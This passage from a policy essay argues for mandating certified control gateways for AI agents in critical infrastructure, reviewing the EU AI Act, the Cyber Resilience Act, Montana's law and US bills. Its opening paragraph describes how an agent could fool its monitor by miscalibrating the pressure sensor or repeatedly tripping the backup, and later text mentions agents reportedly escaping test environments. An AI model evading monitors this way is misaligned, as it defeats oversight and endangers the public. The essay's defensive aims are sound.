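Finally, unlike a faulty autopilot, an AI agent might look for weaknesses in its monitor, or an attacker might use the agent to do so. If the agent could recalibrate the pressure sensor to read 2 bar too low, the monitor would read 6 bar when the true pressure was 8, and would leave the agent in control. The agent could also repeatedly push the pressure just past the threshold, so that the backup cut the power and the town lost its water each time. Tachograph makers have more experience with this kind of problem than aircraft makers, because drivers have always had a motive to cheat. The pumping station's monitor needs its own pressure sensor, wired so that the agent cannot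 reach it, and a rule that keeps the agent disconnected after repeated switches to the backup until an engineer has found the cause.

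## What the law requires of high-risk AI and what has been proposed

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the first comprehensive law on AI in the world, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. From December 2027 at the earliest, makers of "high-risk" systems must provide for human oversight and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't require a certified or formally verified control layer. If the pumping station were in the EU, nothing in the Act would specifically forbid the water company from connecting its agent straight to the pump controller without a gateway.

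### How an AI system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which certain EU product laws require an outside assessment. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is an example. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is on a list in the AI Act. The list includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

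For the pumping station, the answer depends on what "safety component" means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition in July 2026. A component now counts if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only improve convenience or efficiency don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

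The agent seems to meet the second test because its failure could burst the pipes, even though its purpose is to supply water, not to protect anyone. The Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret the Act, complicates this. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A station that relies on the agent for every pressure setting might not function without it, so the agent may not fit this description.

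The agent is probably high-risk, though the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page don't settle this. The page treats an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk, but not an AI that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast can affect the grid's stability, but considers the link to any harm indirect. The agent's link to a burst pipe is much more direct. However, the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

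With the gateway installed, the agent might no longer be classified as high-risk. The Commission excludes an AI tool for maintaining gas pipelines partly because "existing safety systems remain independently operational". The water company could argue that the same applies to its agent, since the gateway prevents it from exceeding 8 bar. If a regulator accepted this argument, the law would reward companies for installing a control layer without requiring them to show that it works. The regulator should not accept it too readily, because the agent could still cut off a town's water.

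The gateway is probably not an AI system. The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and the gateway just applies a rule that a programmer wrote. A trained model in a similar role could well be covered. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists six kinds of safety function from the draft guidelines, including supervising another system that performs a safety function. AI used solely for cybersecurity is excluded from the infrastructure category, so two makers of similar monitoring software could have different duties because they describe its purpose differently.

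### Human oversight and cybersecurity

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The maker can build them in or leave them for the customer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

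A stop button wouldn't protect the pipes if the agent controlled the pump's motor directly. In the earlier example, the pressure could rise by 0.5 bar a second, and by another 1 bar after someone cut the power. If it started to rise from 6 bar, an engineer would have two seconds to notice and press the button. Article 14 is better suited to decisions that take hours, such as whether to reject a job application.

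The preamble comes closer to describing a control layer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The 8-bar check is such a constraint. But Article 14 itself omits this phrase, and a recital cannot create a duty on its own. The recital also doesn't specify what evidence a maker would need to show that the AI cannot override the constraint, so a confident maker might consider a few lines of untested code sufficient.

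The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Makers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to do so. They must also protect it against attackers who tamper with the training data, design inputs to mislead the model, or try to extract confidential information.

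Article 15's cybersecurity requirements cover attacks by "unauthorised third parties". An agent that tries one command after another until one gets through is not a third party, so its behaviour comes under the looser wording on errors and faults. A maker could therefore meet all of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements without ever testing whether the agent can get around its own limits. The gateway's Security Target, by contrast, treats the agent as the attacker.

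### When makers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. Sometimes this involves a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the July 2026 amendments divide the work as follows.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
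|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The maker or a notified body if the maker has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment and the other listed uses | The maker |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, which can be the maker if it has applied standards covering all the AI requirements |
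| AI in machinery | Whoever the EU's machinery law requires |

The maker of the water company's agent would carry out its own assessment of the agent, however dangerous the installation. The EU's rules for tachographs are much stricter, because they require an outside evaluation.

A maker that later modifies the agent substantially must repeat the assessment. Replacing the agent's model could well count as a substantial modification, but the maker would again be checking its own work. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the maker planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

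Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't amount to a Common Criteria evaluation. The assessors would examine the maker's quality management and technical documents, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to prove properties of a control layer or try to attack it.

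### What a cybersecurity certificate is worth

A maker can satisfy part of the Act with a voluntary cybersecurity certificate. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities presume that a system certified through an official EU cybersecurity scheme, such as the EUCC, meets the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covers.

If the gateway had an EUCC certificate at the "high" level, the certificate would be good evidence that an attacker could not change the stored limit. It would not show whether someone had poisoned the agent's training data, a risk that Article 15 also covers. The certificate would also cover only the gateway, while the presumption applies to a certified AI system, so the maker would need to make the gateway part of that system. Even then, the presumption would cover only part of Article 15.

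The July 2026 amendments also treat a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. For many products, the maker can itself declare that the conditions are met, so it has little reason to spend $300,000 on an evaluation that brings the same legal benefit.

### Later dates and missing standards

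The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission must write similar requirements into the existing machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. Many national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready either. The Act's requirements are broad, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into procedures that a maker can follow and an assessor can check. In July, Denmark's standards organisation reported in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (ds.dk) that work on the standards was continuing. The Commission must also request further standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together.

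A maker that sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Most AI companies change their products too often to benefit for long, but a maker of industrial equipment might leave an old model and its known faults unchanged for years.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

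Article 8 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets the European Commission require makers of "critical" products to obtain an EU cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" level or above, if a suitable certification scheme exists. The Act's list of critical products includes smart cards, secure hardware boxes and the gateways in smart electricity meters, and the Commission can add other categories. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

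When one of these products is also a high-risk AI system, a maker that could otherwise assess its own AI system must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures for the cybersecurity part. The provision, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, covers both critical products that need a certificate and those that don't yet need one.

The pumping-station gateway isn't on the critical list, but it might count as a firewall, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessment for firewalls. The assessor would look for weaknesses that let an attacker take control of the gateway. Unless someone had made the 8 bar limit one of the gateway's security requirements, the assessment would not cover whether the gateway enforces it, and the gateway could pass with the wrong rule.

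This law is still the shortest route to a European mandate. The Commission could add AI control gateways to the critical list, and certification bodies could adopt a Protection Profile that requires the gateways to enforce limits on an untrusted AI. But the Commission's power covers only products, so it could make manufacturers certify the gateways they sell without being able to make the water company buy one.

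### Montana's law on AI in critical infrastructure

At least one American state, Montana, has a law about AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it is much weaker than early descriptions suggest. When introduced in January 2025, the bill required operators to be able to shut the AI down and return to human control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*. The legislature removed this requirement. The last page of the enrolled text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), shows that "shutdown capabilities" in the title was replaced with "a risk management policy".

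An operator must write this policy after it starts using the AI. The policy must be reasonable, and the operator must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, when writing it. The law sets no deadline or penalty, and it doesn't require operators to show the policy to anyone. It also refers to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001. The error remains in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

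The duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define. The act also exempts AI that performs "a narrow procedural task", and a water company could claim that adjusting the pressure by half a bar is such a task.

The rest of the act makes a mandate harder to impose. State and local authorities may restrict the private use of computers only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Protecting a town from burst pipes should qualify as such an interest, but the company could argue that a written policy would achieve it less restrictively. A county that required certified gateways would then have to prove that a written policy was not enough. Montana's legislature could pass a new law.

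### Proposals in Congress and elsewhere

Federal proposals focus on the companies that train the most advanced models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

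The FRONTIER Act followed in July. As introduced, it would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like certification, audits would involve an outsider. But an auditor needs something to check against, and the version that Trahan has since revised sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

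Transformer describes two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. Liability might indirectly encourage control layers, since a developer who has to pay for such harm may insist that customers install a gateway. None of the duties Transformer describes would apply to the gateway itself.

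These proposals are some way from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

AI companies also set their own rules. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution", and the version published in January 2026 generally prioritizes not undermining human oversight over being helpful. These rules can keep a bad model off the market, but the company that wrote them also decides whether it has followed them. They also depend on training, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The water company can do little with either framework beyond choosing its supplier more carefully.

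In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international compact under which humans would always keep control of AI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### The case for a mandate

A requirement for a certified gateway would be much easier to enforce than Article 14. Under Article 14, an inspector has to judge from long documents and arguments whether people can "effectively" oversee an agent. To check for a certified gateway, the inspector can open the cabinet, compare the version with the certificate and follow the cables to the pump. Two inspectors would usually reach the same conclusion, and so would a court.

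Regulators also wouldn't have to judge the model's values. People disagree about what those values should be, and nobody can reliably measure them. The 8-bar check doesn't depend on them, so the regulator can write the rule without predicting what models will be like in five years.

Proof used to be too expensive to require. At seL4's rate, the gateway's proof would cost almost $1 million. If Philipp's rough estimate of a 20- to 40-fold saving from AI applied here, the cost would fall to between $23,000 and $46,000. Spread over two hundred gateways, the higher figure would add $230 to each, compared with $1,500 for the evaluation. Lawmakers who want a cheaper mandate should therefore focus on reducing the cost of the evaluation.

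These arguments support a mandate only where an AI system could cause most of the serious harm only by issuing one of a few commands, so they don't apply to a system that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts.

### Objections and replies

**Nobody has settled the specifications.** A law can't require makers to prove that an AI system is safe when nobody can define "safe" mathematically. Even for pumps, experts may disagree about whether to limit only the pressure or also how fast it changes. A law can still require the gateway to enforce whatever numerical limits its owner has entered. A Protection Profile can leave the numbers blank for the owner to fill in and justify for each site. This approach works for pressure, speed, dose and spending, but lawmakers shouldn't impose a mandate where nobody can name the quantity to limit.

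There are too few evaluators. American laboratories completed about two evaluations a month between 2002 and 2006. At that rate, evaluating a hundred new gateway products would take more than four years. The evaluators would also need to understand formal specifications, which few people do. The EU has just postponed duties under its AI law, partly because its assessment bodies weren't ready.

The number of products matters more than the number of pumping stations, though, because one certificate can cover thousands of identical boxes. A laboratory can also let a computer check the proofs and spend its own time on the specification. This makes the shortage manageable for one narrow type of product if governments pay for training before the deadline, but it would not be manageable for every AI system on the EU's list.

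Certification would be too slow for the agent, because AI companies release new models every few weeks and evaluations take months or years. This matters much less for the gateway, whose code has no reason to change when the model does. The gateway will still need security repairs, and an AI that is good at finding flaws will make them more urgent. The law should let owners install an urgent repair at once and have it certified afterwards, which needn't take long if an AI can redo the proof.

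**Certificates can create false confidence.** A company might advertise "certified AI" when an evaluator has examined only the software that controls it. Its engineers might then monitor the AI less carefully or give it more to do. Windows 2000's certificate assumed there were no hostile users, so it could mislead buyers in a similar way.

Regulators could ban such advertising and require a one-page summary on the cabinet stating that the gateway keeps the setting at or below 8 bar, doesn't ensure a minimum supply, and assumes that no other cable reaches the pump. That would help, but people often ignore labels. Making the owner show that the assumptions hold at each site would protect better, because an engineer who has traced the cables knows what the certificate depends on. Some false confidence will probably remain, which is a reason to keep the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

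**Large companies would dominate the market.** A maker that sells twenty thousand boxes instead of two hundred pays only $15 a box for the same evaluation. Small makers may give up, and the remaining ones could raise prices or design their gateways to work only with their own AI agents. A single dominant product would also be a single point of failure, like the library behind the ROCA flaw.

Governments could pay for an open-source gateway core and its proof, which any maker could build on. The law could also require makers to publish the format of the gateway's messages, so that any agent can use it. A shared core would reduce costs for small makers but increase the damage from any flaw in it. No rule avoids this trade-off completely, but paying two separate teams to each build a core would be a sensible compromise, because the core is small and proofs have become cheap.

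### What a workable requirement would specify

A requirement along these lines would need to settle at least the following:

- Which systems it covers. It could apply to any AI whose commands can change pressure, speed, temperature, voltage or a similar quantity in a listed type of facility. It should include an AI that only "recommends" settings if a person approves nearly all of them without an independent check. Otherwise companies could avoid the gateway by paying someone to click "accept".
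- What the gateway must enforce. The owner should set upper and lower limits, and limits on the rate of change where these matter, and a qualified engineer who doesn't work for the AI's supplier should approve them. The gateway must refuse messages it cannot interpret, and the AI must have no means of changing the limits.
- How much evidence the maker must supply. A reasonable level would be EAL4 with the vulnerability analysis from EAL6, as for tachographs, plus a machine-checked proof about the code. The evaluators should treat the AI as the attacker and should introduce deliberate faults to test whether the proof then fails.
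- What someone must inspect at each site. This includes other cables, maintenance ports, the lock on the cabinet, the software version and the entered limits. The owner should repeat the inspection after any change to the equipment.
- What happens when the AI goes on testing the limits. The gateway should log each refusal with its reason, and after repeated refusals it should disconnect the AI and hold a setting that the engineers have chosen in advance.
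- How repairs work. Owners should install urgent repairs immediately, and the maker should have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to get the repaired version certified.
- Who can grant exceptions. Only the regulator should be able to, for a limited time and with published reasons.
- When it starts. The date should depend on a finished Protection Profile, at least two certified products from different makers, and enough trained evaluators.

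The last condition is based on what happened with the AI Act. Lawmakers set a date expecting the standards to be ready by then, and the EU had to postpone it when they weren't. Starting the deadline only when the profile is finished avoids that problem, but it gives makers who dislike the mandate a reason to delay the profile. The regulator should therefore be able to write the profile itself if the standards bodies take too long.
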